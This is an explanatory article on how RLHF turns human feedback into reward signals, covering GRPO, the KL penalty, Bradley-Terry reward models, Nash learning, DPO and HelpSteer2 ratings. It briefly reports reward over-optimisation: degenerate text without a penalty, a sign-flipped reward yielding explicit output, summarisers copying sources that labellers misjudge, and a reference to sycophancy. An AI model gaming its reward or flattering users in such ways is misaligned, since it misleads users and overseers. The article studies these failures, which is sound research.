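# Turning human feedback into reward signals for training language models

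## What a reward signal is and how training uses it

A large language model first learns to predict text. In this stage, called pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that it gives more probability to the text that comes next in an enormous body of writing. The resulting model is fluent but not very helpful. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the pre-trained Llama 3.1 405B the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

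The training that follows pretraining is called post-training, and much of it is reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, each response gets a number called the reward signal, and training makes the responses with high numbers more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the family of methods that get this number from people's judgements. People rarely supply numbers that training can use directly. They pick the better of two answers, give star ratings, press a thumbs-up button, or find out later whether the advice worked, and someone has to decide how to turn each kind of feedback into a number.

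### Tokens, responses and the policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the model that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained on human judgements, has 50,257 of them. Given a prompt, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the response ends. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

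$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Researchers call the language model the policy, written $\pi$, when they treat it as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. A response whose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02. Training changes these probabilities by changing the model's parameters, rather than editing responses directly.

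Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, translate the other reinforcement learning terms in the same way. The prompt is the state and the response is the action. Many methods also treat each prompt as independent of the others, a simplification that suits a single question and answer better than a conversation, where the assistant's message affects what the user writes next.

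### One training step

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes ChatGPT's training loop. The company gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, rates them according to the reward signals, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

"Higher" needs a point of comparison. A score of 1 is good news if this prompt usually gets 0 and bad news if it usually gets 3. What training uses is the advantage, meaning how much better a response did than expected, and algorithms differ in where the expectation comes from. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard choice in early RLHF, trains a second network to predict it. That network is typically about as large as the policy, which makes it expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples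 several responses to the same prompt and uses their average score as the expectation. For a group of $G$ responses with scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If four responses have scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0, their mean is 1. The squared distances from the mean are 1, 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.5. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71.

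| Response | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +1 | +1.41 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | −1 | −1.41 |

In the basic version, every token of a response gets the response's advantage, whether or not that token helped earn the score. The update therefore raises the probability of each token in A and lowers that of each token in D, while B and C add nothing to it. A clipping rule limits the size of the step. If the allowed band is 20% either way, a token in A that started at probability 0.10 gets no further push in that update once it reaches 0.12.

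Adding 10 to every score changes the group to 12, 11, 11 and 10 and raises the mean to 11, but the advantages stay the same. The scores have no meaningful zero, and only the differences between them affect training. Multiplying every score by 10 doesn't change the advantages either, since the standard deviation grows tenfold along with the gaps. This is convenient, but it can amplify noise. Scores of 1.01, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99 also produce advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so if differences of a hundredth are noise in the scoring, training responds to them as strongly as it would to real differences. If all four scores are identical, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

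In practice the groups are larger. *DeepSeekMath* used a pool of about 144,000 mathematics questions, drew 64 responses to each question, and scored them with a reward model, a separate model that outputs a score for a response in its context. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark.

### The objective and the KL penalty

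Over many such steps, the usual aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The left-hand term is the expected reward, which is the average score of the policy's own responses over the training prompts. The right-hand term is the KL (Kullback-Leibler) penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the same model before reinforcement learning began. The KL divergence is the average of $\log[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$ over the policy's responses. If the reference model gives a response a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the policy gives it 4 in 1,000, the logarithm is 1.39, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty on that response is 0.14 points of reward.

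Ziegler and colleagues give the policy that would maximise this objective exactly. It multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model and one scores a single point higher. Under the ideal policy, the higher-scoring response is 2.7 times as likely as the other at $\beta = 1$, 7.4 times at $\beta = 0.5$, and about 22,000 times at $\beta = 0.1$. Adding a constant to all rewards still makes no difference, but their scale matters here, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

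According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most trustworthy. Moving too far from those responses leads to over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while real quality falls. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty from a task that rewarded cheerful text, the policy ended up producing strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

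In the same project, a bug accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, while a matching flip in the penalty kept the policy close to natural language. The instructions told labellers to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, so the policy quickly learned to write nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem after it finished. The penalty kept the text readable, but it doesn't protect against a reward that favours the wrong outputs.

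*Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) uses the advantage formula above for mathematics problems but omits the KL penalty. Omitting it is plausibly safe because the rewards come from a rule-based check of the answer, which a policy has fewer ways to exploit than a learned score.

### Why feedback is not yet a reward

The objective requires a numerical reward $r(x,y)$ for any response to any prompt. Human feedback fails to meet this requirement in several ways.

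A reward signal is often relative. Choosing one answer over another doesn't show whether either is good. A reward model can still learn from such choices through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that relates the probability of preferring one answer to the difference between the two answers' scores. However, Liu and colleagues point out that the data then determine only the differences between scores. The designer can choose where to set zero. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set it so that answers written by their labellers had an average score of 0.

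Feedback is also coarse. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, so it doesn't show whether the winner was slightly clearer or the loser was dangerously wrong. Finer judgements are harder to keep consistent. Ziegler and colleagues first used ratings from 1 to 10 but dropped them, partly because two good labellers would use the scale differently and partly because scores drifted as labellers got used to the changing policy.

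Human labels are also scarce. The same team had at most 60,000 for a training run of 2 million responses, or about one for every 33. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) judged in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that using people directly as the reward would be prohibitively expensive. That expense is the main reason for using reward models, which can score a very large number of responses after being trained on a small number of human judgements.

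Feedback tends to come late. Stiennon and colleagues gave each summary a single score, only after it was complete, and their summaries were shorter than 48 tokens. An assistant that edits files or books travel may take hundreds of actions before anyone knows whether it succeeded. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward based only on success or failure as extremely sparse and inefficient, since a learner that has not yet reached the goal cannot tell whether it is getting closer.

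Feedback comes from particular people with particular reasons, and this is the hardest problem to fix with arithmetic. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The contractors had not written most of the prompts and had to guess what the users wanted. They were instructed to put helpfulness to the user first in training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the reward and the test measured somewhat different things. The reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training data 69.6% of the time, nearly as often as for labellers inside it (72.4%). But labellers can agree with one another and still judge the wrong thing. Ziegler and colleagues found that their summarising policy had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, 98% of the time on news articles, and that labellers preferred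 the results to human-written summaries for 84% of those articles. Copied sentences are quick to check for accuracy. The researchers concluded that the labellers' idea of quality was not the one they had meant to teach.

### From video clips to mixed rewards

The method began with simulated robots and Atari games. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues had contractors compare clips one or two seconds long, and trained a simulated robot to do a backflip from about an hour of human judgement. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 in 2019. 5,000 comparisons were enough to change the style of its prose, but 60,000 produced a summariser that copied from its source text. Stiennon and colleagues responded in 2020 by collecting labels in large batches and supervising labellers closely. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against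 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated examples. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to customers' requests in general. They trained a model to imitate demonstrations, fitted a reward model to rankings, then used PPO to train the first model against the reward model. Labellers preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, which preceded ChatGPT, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

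RLHF is now one of several components of post-training, which Lambert divides into imitation of good responses, preference training, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer. In an example from RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, a model asked for the sum of all primes below 20 earns a reward of 1 for answering 77. *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises making tasks checkable wherever possible, since a program returns the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run. For open-ended work that a program cannot check, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the recent turn to rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that a language model marks one by one.

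Many systems mix these sources. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports a case in which combining checks for closed problems with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, bases half the reward on a rubric and splits the rest among format, citations and use of search. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a 2026 conversation between two researchers who had worked on such recipes, Lambert says that reward models are still used but are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning, and guesses that synthetic data now plays a much bigger role than human preferences. Several leading labs also train separate specialist models in mathematics, coding and other fields, then merge them into one. Human feedback is still needed to judge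 what no program can check, and it has to be used alongside rewards on quite different scales.

### The designer's decisions

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a script that renames holiday photos by date. The product shows two scripts, and the user picks the shorter one. The assistant then explains how to run it, and the user gives that message a thumbs-up. At the end of the chat, the user rates the whole conversation 4 out of 5. When the script runs that evening, it skips every photo from one of the family's two cameras.

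The conversation now carries a comparison, a thumbs-up, a rating and a task outcome, and they disagree. To turn them into a reward, the designer has to settle the following, roughly in this order:

1. What scores the choice between the two scripts implies. It gives an order but no distance, and the user may simply have liked the short one because it was short.
2. What a 4 is worth. From someone who gives everything a 5 it is a complaint.
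3. What the thumbs-up and the failed run are evidence of. The user pressed the button before trying the script. The run is much closer to what the user wanted, though an unusual camera might be partly to blame.
4. How to put the signals on a common scale and how heavily to weigh each. OpenAI notes that the set of signals and their relative weights shape the behaviour that comes out of training.
5. Which tokens of the script to blame. The fault may lie in one line that reads the date, while basic GRPO would penalise every line alike.
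6. Which turns to blame. The explanation was clear and the script was wrong, so one number for the whole trajectory would misjudge one of them. The user's replies along the way may help to tell them apart.
7. How far ahead to look. A reward that stops at the end of the chat makes this script more likely next time, and one that waits until the evening may make it less likely.
8. How to find out whether a higher reward still means better scripts once the policy has trained on it for a while. That takes a test outside the reward itself, such as folders of photos from cameras that played no part in training.

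## Turning pairwise comparisons into scores

One user's choice of the shorter photo script shows which script they prefer, but not by how much. Many users' choices can show the size of the difference, because people disagree more when two options are close in quality. If 51 of 100 people prefer script A to script B, the scripts are probably about equally good, but if 99 do, they probably aren't. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, turns this idea into a formula, and most reward models for language use it.

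### From choices to a formula

Give each response a positive strength $p$, and let A's chance of beating B be A's share of the two strengths combined:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

A response of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 three times in four. A neural network can output any number, including negative ones, so Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, follows the usual practice of writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$ and having the network output the score $r$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r(A)}$ gives

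$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$$

where $\sigma$, the logistic function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each extra point of gap between the scores multiplies the odds on A by about 2.7.

| Share preferring A | Odds on A | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
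| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

Early RLHF papers didn't explain where the randomness in people's choices comes from. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that produces the Bradley-Terry formula. Each response has a single true score, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the annotator picks whichever response has the higher total. If the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, the result is exactly Bradley-Terry. If it follows a normal distribution, the result is the psychologist Louis Thurstone's older model. The choice between these distributions makes little difference. Most objections to the model are to its assumption that a response has the same true score for everybody, which matters much more.

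A designer can check the formula's predictions. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, which are odds of 3 to 1 in each case. The odds multiply, so A should beat C at odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. Thurstone's version predicts 91%. With 100 comparisons of each pair, the prediction and the measured rate are each uncertain by about 3 percentage points, so a measured rate of 75% would be strong evidence against the formula.

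Such a failure is easy to construct, even with perfectly consistent raters. Suppose half the raters rank the responses A, B, C, a quarter rank them C, A, B, and a quarter rank them B, C, A. Then A beats B and B beats C 75% of the time each, but A beats C only 50% of the time.

### Fitting the scores

To fit the model, training looks for the scores under which the choices people actually made were most probable. Taking logarithms turns the product of all those probabilities into a sum, and flipping the sign turns it into a loss to minimise. For one preference pair the loss is

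$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

The slope of this loss determines how strongly one comparison pushes the two scores apart. Its magnitude equals the probability the model gave to the rater preferring the response they actually rejected.

| Current gap (chosen minus rejected) | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|
| −1.10 | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1.10 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
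| 2.20 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

If three of four raters choose A, the pushes balance when A's score leads by 1.10. At that gap, each of the three votes for A widens the gap with a push of 0.25, and the one vote against A narrows it with a push of 0.75. Minimizing the loss therefore gives the 1.10 in the earlier table.

If all four choose A, the best-fitting gap is infinite. This is the normal situation, since most datasets contain each pair only once and a single vote is always unanimous. The scores stay finite partly because the same network scores every response, so a conflicting choice about a similar pair narrows the gap, and partly because training is short. Lambert reports that a single pass through the data is the most common practice, to avoid overfitting.

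The network is a language model with a different last layer. Normally that layer turns the internal state, a long list of numbers, into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Liu, Shi and Sun describe the usual conversion, which replaces this layer with one that outputs a single number. In a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, the internal state holds 4,096 numbers, and the new layer multiplies each by a learned weight and adds the results. The software takes the score at the last real token of the response, skipping any padding, because the network processes text from left to right, so only the state at that position depends on the whole text. It scores the chosen and rejected responses separately, each with the prompt in front, and then subtracts one score from the other. If the internal states were held fixed, training would be ordinary logistic regression on the difference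 between the two responses' states, but training usually adjusts the whole network.

Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare anonymous chatbots, uses the same formula in an easier setting. By Sun and colleagues' count, 130 chatbots had taken part in more than 26,000 comparisons each, which is more than enough to estimate one score per chatbot. A reward dataset has only $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ responses, while estimating a separate score for every response would take at least on the order of $N \log N$. The network instead learns which features of a text go with winning, so it can score a response that has never been compared.

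Sun and colleagues prove that with enough comparisons, the fitted score gaps approach the true ones, provided a true score exists and varies smoothly with the features. Gaps are hardest to measure for lopsided pairs, because win rates of 99% and 99.9% look almost the same in a dataset but correspond to gaps of 4.60 and 6.91.

### Scores for different prompts have no common zero

Suppose a reward model gives two poems scores of 2 and 1, and two answers to a tax question scores of 52 and 51. Subtracting 50 from both tax scores changes none of the predicted choices. No rater compared a poem with a tax answer, so the data don't determine how far apart the two pairs of scores should be. In general, adding any amount $f(x)$ that depends only on the prompt $x$ to the scores leaves the loss unchanged.

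For much of training this does no harm. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that two reward functions differing only by such an offset $f(x)$ lead to the same best policy under the KL-penalised objective. GRPO removes the offset when it subtracts the average score for the prompt. The offset causes problems when someone uses raw scores across prompts, for instance by keeping every response that scores above 1.5, or by reading a higher average as progress after the mix of prompts has changed. Some projects remove the offset by shifting the scores so that each prompt averages zero, but a prompt with only bad answers then looks the same as one with only good answers.

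Sun, Shen and Ton propose having annotators compare answers to different prompts. In a plain-language account of their work, they liken comparing answers only within each prompt to ranking young footballers who play only within their own city, which can't show which city has the better players. Comparing across prompts should also make the labels more accurate, because the differences in quality are larger on average. In one calculation, annotators order 67.5% of pairs correctly, and quadrupling the variance of the true scores raises this to 77.8%. In their experiments, cross-prompt comparisons brought significant gains when the responses to each prompt were too similar. However, a person asked whether a poem is better than an answer about taxes may partly be judging which request was easier, which the policy can't change.

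### Preferences that go in a circle

A score places all responses on one line, so it can't represent a population that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) shows that such a cycle can arise even when every rater is consistent. If the three groups of raters from the earlier example each make up a third of the population, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

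Their alternative keeps the comparison. A preference model reads two responses together and outputs the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Training then looks for the policy

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

which is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In game theory this is a Nash equilibrium. For a symmetrical cycle it means giving each response a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. In practice the policy writes one response, an opponent writes another, and the preference probability minus one half serves as the reward. In the version that did best, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference model.

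Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash policy treats a divided population better than maximising the fitted score does. If the groups are 36%, 32% and 32%, a policy that maximised the fitted score would always answer A, while the Nash policy would give A 36% of the time, B 28% and C 36%. The KL penalty narrows this difference. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that gives the three answers equally often, the best policy under the fitted scores would give A about 52% of the time, B 30% and C 18%.

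Researchers have long argued over whether individual people have cyclic preferences. The recent measurements are of language models acting as judges, so they don't show how often majorities of human raters form cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, reports transitivity violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains cycles in a model's repeated choices as the result of mixing several consistent orderings, the same mechanism as in the three groups.

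Some cycles also matter less than others. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that one response can beat every rival by a majority even while weaker responses form a cycle among themselves. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes that the computation needed to rank candidates with a pairwise model grows with the square of their number. For a group of 64 responses, a reward model computes 64 scores, while a full pairwise ranking needs 2,016 comparisons.

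On a summarisation task, a large language model acting as judge preferred one version of the Nash method to an RLHF baseline 59.8% of the time. The experiments don't establish which method is better. Munos and colleagues say that a fair comparison is difficult because the two pipelines depend on different learned models, and that they did not set out to show that either is superior.

### How the fit adds up disagreeing raters

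Even when raters' disagreements don't form a cycle, the fit has to combine them. At the best fit, the number of wins the model predicts for each response equals the number it actually had. Among responses that faced the same opponents, the scores therefore follow the same order as the average win rates. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this and identify the rule as the Borda count, a voting system that ranks candidates by how often voters place them above the others. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that influenced a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater was or which instructions they were following.

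Under a Borda count, the ranking of two responses can depend on a third. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B with 60% of the votes, but everyone ranks B above C, so B's average win rate is 70% to A's 60% and B gets the higher score. Without C in the dataset, A would get the higher score. Munos and colleagues prove more generally that when preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the fitted scores depend on which responses people compared. A policy that starts writing different responses may therefore need a new reward model even if nobody's preferences have changed.

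Now suppose that of every 100 users, 60 gain 1 from A and nothing from B, while 40 gain 5 from B and nothing from A. Giving everyone A produces a total gain of 60, while giving everyone B produces 200. If users reliably pick their own favourite, A wins 60% of comparisons and its score is 0.41 higher than B's. At $\beta = 0.1$, the KL-penalised policy will then favour A over B by 58 to 1 if the reference model gave them equally often.

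Siththaranjan and colleagues describe the same problem in a hypothetical assistant for college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Feedback from this majority trains the assistant to mention the grant less, which makes its answers slightly better for most users and much worse for those who need the money.

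The 60/40 result depends on people choosing reliably. Suppose instead that each user's choices follow a Bradley-Terry formula, with that user's gains as the scores. The 60 users with only 1 at stake pick A 73% of the time, the 40 with 5 at stake pick B more than 99% of the time, and A wins 44% of comparisons. To win a majority, A would need its supporters to choose it more than about five times in six. The mistakes are informative because people make more of them when they care less. A label-cleaning step that replaces each person's inconsistent answers with their most common one would remove this information and could make the reward worse for users as a whole.

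The majority result is defensible. Adding up gains assumes that one person's 5 is five times another person's 1, and comparisons contain no such information. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They prove that the fitted order matches average benefit when hidden differences between raters act like random noise of the same kind on every response. The 60/40 case breaks that condition because raters disagree much more about B's value than A's. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average benefit from this kind of comparison, even with unlimited data. Asking people how strongly they prefer an answer would help, and Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) note in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that binary labels discard this information.

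### How much the users can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage with a ratio they call distortion: the average benefit of the best possible policy divided by the average benefit of the policy that training produces. They put every user's benefit on a scale from 0 to 1 and let $k$ stand for how reliably users choose. A user who gains 1 more from A than from B picks A with probability $\sigma(k)$. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

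$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

when there are many possible responses. At $k = 1$ this is 1.08, a small loss. At $k = 5$ it is 2.53, so in the worst case users get about 40% of the benefit they could have had.

The proof uses a population that appears indifferent between all responses. At $k = 5$, a fifth of users gain 1 from response A and nothing from any other, while the rest gain nothing from A and 0.1 from every other response. The minority almost always chooses A, but the majority rejects it only 62% of the time, so A wins half its comparisons overall. Every other pair is also tied. The data therefore don't distinguish A from the other responses, although its average benefit is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08.

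Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee. For large $k$, the worst case for standard RLHF is at least about twice as bad, and it can grow exponentially with $k$ when the policy has to stay close to a reference model. This exponential growth requires most of the comparisons to involve a response that the policy is hardly allowed to produce. The fit is then accurate for that response but poor for the responses the policy can readily produce. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the compared responses come from the reference model, which is close to normal practice.

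Losses on real ratings may be much smaller than these bounds. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees, trained on one simulated comparison per person, and measured the benefit on held-out ratings. Under Nash learning, the worst-off group had a distortion of 1.28, meaning it got 78% of the benefit that the best single policy for that group would have provided. A policy that could see which groups each person belonged to reduced the distortion to 1.08. Choosing among four coffees is very different from generating open-ended text, but the result suggests that tailoring a policy to people's groups can recover much of the benefit lost by averaging.

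A reward model can at least flag relevant differences that nobody has recorded. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one to output a range of possible scores for each response. Their data mixed comparisons in which raters chose the more helpful response with others in which they chose the more harmless one, and the model received no labels distinguishing the two. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers, a standard reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. Judging each response by the low end of its range reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

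### Whether the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues answer many complaints about Bradley-Terry by arguing that choosing the best of several responses requires only scores that put them in the right order, not accurate win probabilities. They therefore also trained an ordinary classifier to label single responses as winners or losers, and used its confidence as the score. Across more than 12,000 runs, the classifier performed about as well as Bradley-Terry in most settings, and better when labels were few or noisy.

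This defence works when the system generates several responses and keeps the top one. It is weaker for reinforcement learning, where the size of the gaps between scores affects the update. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 put three responses in the same order as scores of 0, 1 and 10. GRPO turns the first set into advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22, and the second into −0.82, −0.59 and +1.41, so the middle response goes from neutral to discouraged. The defence also doesn't help with the Pell Grant example, where the order itself is wrong. Sun and colleagues assume a single true score that annotators perceive imperfectly, and the work on hidden context starts by rejecting that assumption.

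### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy on preference pairs without fitting a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the ideal policy under the KL-penalised objective. If $Z(x)$ is the total that the formula divides by to make the probabilities sum to 1, solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

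$Z(x)$ would be very expensive to compute, since it is a sum over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula ignores anything that depends only on the prompt. Substituting this reward into the loss makes $Z(x)$ cancel:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

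Here $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The policy's probabilities act as the reward model. A response's implicit reward is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability when training began.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training has raised the chosen response's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000 and lowered the rejected one's from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. Their implicit rewards are 0.14 and −0.07, and the gap of 0.21 corresponds to a 55% chance of preferring the chosen response. To reach 75%, the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's must grow to $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, times its starting value. If the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one's probability stays the same, each token needs to become only about 6% more likely.

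DPO is much simpler to run because the policy doesn't have to generate anything during training and the loss is an ordinary classification loss. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and matched or beat it on summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

However, the implicit reward is less accurate on new text than an explicit reward model. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) compared the two kinds of model at sizes from 2 to 7 billion parameters and found that the implicit ones consistently did worse. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) attribute the gap to implicit models relying more on superficial cues in individual tokens. This fits the formula, which computes the implicit reward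 from the probabilities of the exact words used, so a good paraphrase of a winning answer may not get a similar score.

The theory behind DPO also assumes that the policy network can represent the ideal policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) finds that if it can, DPO and RLHF perform equally well with unlimited data. If it can't, RLHF with an accurate reward model still finds the best policy the network can represent, but DPO may not. DPO's loss also depends only on the relative probability of the two responses, so it can fall while both become less likely, as long as the rejected response's probability falls faster.

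DPO skips the reward model but has the same problems adding up the preferences of raters who disagree, because it fits the same formula to the same choices. Gölz and colleagues show that DPO's distortion equals that of RLHF. DPO also leaves the designer without a separate scorer for filtering new responses or for combining comparisons with other evidence. The owner of the photo-script assistant also has a thumbs-up, a rating of 4 and a failed run, and would have to turn each into a preference pair before DPO could use it.

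## Collecting graded ratings and turning them into scores

Graded feedback records how strong a judgement is, which a plain choice between two answers leaves out. Annotators either rate each response separately, usually from 1 to 5, or compare two responses on a scale that runs from "slightly better" to "much better". Several formulas turn these grades into scores, but which one is used matters less than one might expect, and which labels are kept matters at least as much.

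### Rating one response or grading a pair

NVIDIA has collected both kinds of grade for the same responses, which makes its data unusually useful for comparing the two kinds. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected two responses to each of about 10,000 prompts, most of them from conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share. At least three annotators rated every response on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

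*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) added direct comparisons of the same pairs. Three to five annotators per pair each picked one of six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". They could mark both responses invalid but couldn't call a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look for small differences. The guidelines reserved "much better" for cases such as a correct answer compared with a wrong one, while "slightly better" covered minor differences and personal taste.

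Ratings and graded comparisons mostly agree. The difference between two responses' helpfulness ratings has a correlation of 0.90 with their graded comparison. However, annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the cases where both had the same rating, because five levels are too few to capture small differences in quality. But ratings record how good each response is, which comparisons do not. A comparison can grade one response "slightly better" whether the pair is rated 5 and 4 or 2 and 1.

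Ratings are also harder to compare between people. A 4 is two standard deviations below average for a rater whose scores average 4.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4, but one standard deviation above average for a rater whose scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 1. A designer can correct for this by subtracting each rater's average and dividing by their standard deviation. This works only if each rater has graded many responses, and if overall quality was similar from rater to rater. Otherwise the correction raises the scores of a rater who saw worse responses, as if that rater were strict. For HelpSteer2, each annotator rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, which at least keeps the difference between the two scores meaningful.

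### How filtering raises agreement

The researchers measured agreement with quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa, which compares the squared distance between annotators' labels with the distance that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared distance observed}}{\text{average squared distance expected by chance}}$$

Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The raw comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference had a kappa of 0.489. For each pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three grades closest to one another, and dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points. This removed 10% of pairs and raised kappa to 0.843. They then averaged the three grades, rounded the result, and dropped the 22% of pairs whose result was zero. The remaining 7,118 pairs had a kappa of 0.878.

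The procedure itself produces much of this rise. If two annotators picked among the six grades at random, kappa would be 0. In 20 of the 36 equally likely combinations, the two grades are within two points of each other, and kappa for those 20 alone is 0.81. Removing the two combinations that average zero raises it to 0.86.

The share of pairs that survive the rule about spread is better evidence of quality. The rule would remove 72% of pairs if three annotators graded at random. It removed 10% of the real pairs, although some of those had five grades from which to take the closest three. This difference, rather than the kappa of 0.878, shows that the annotators were far from guessing.

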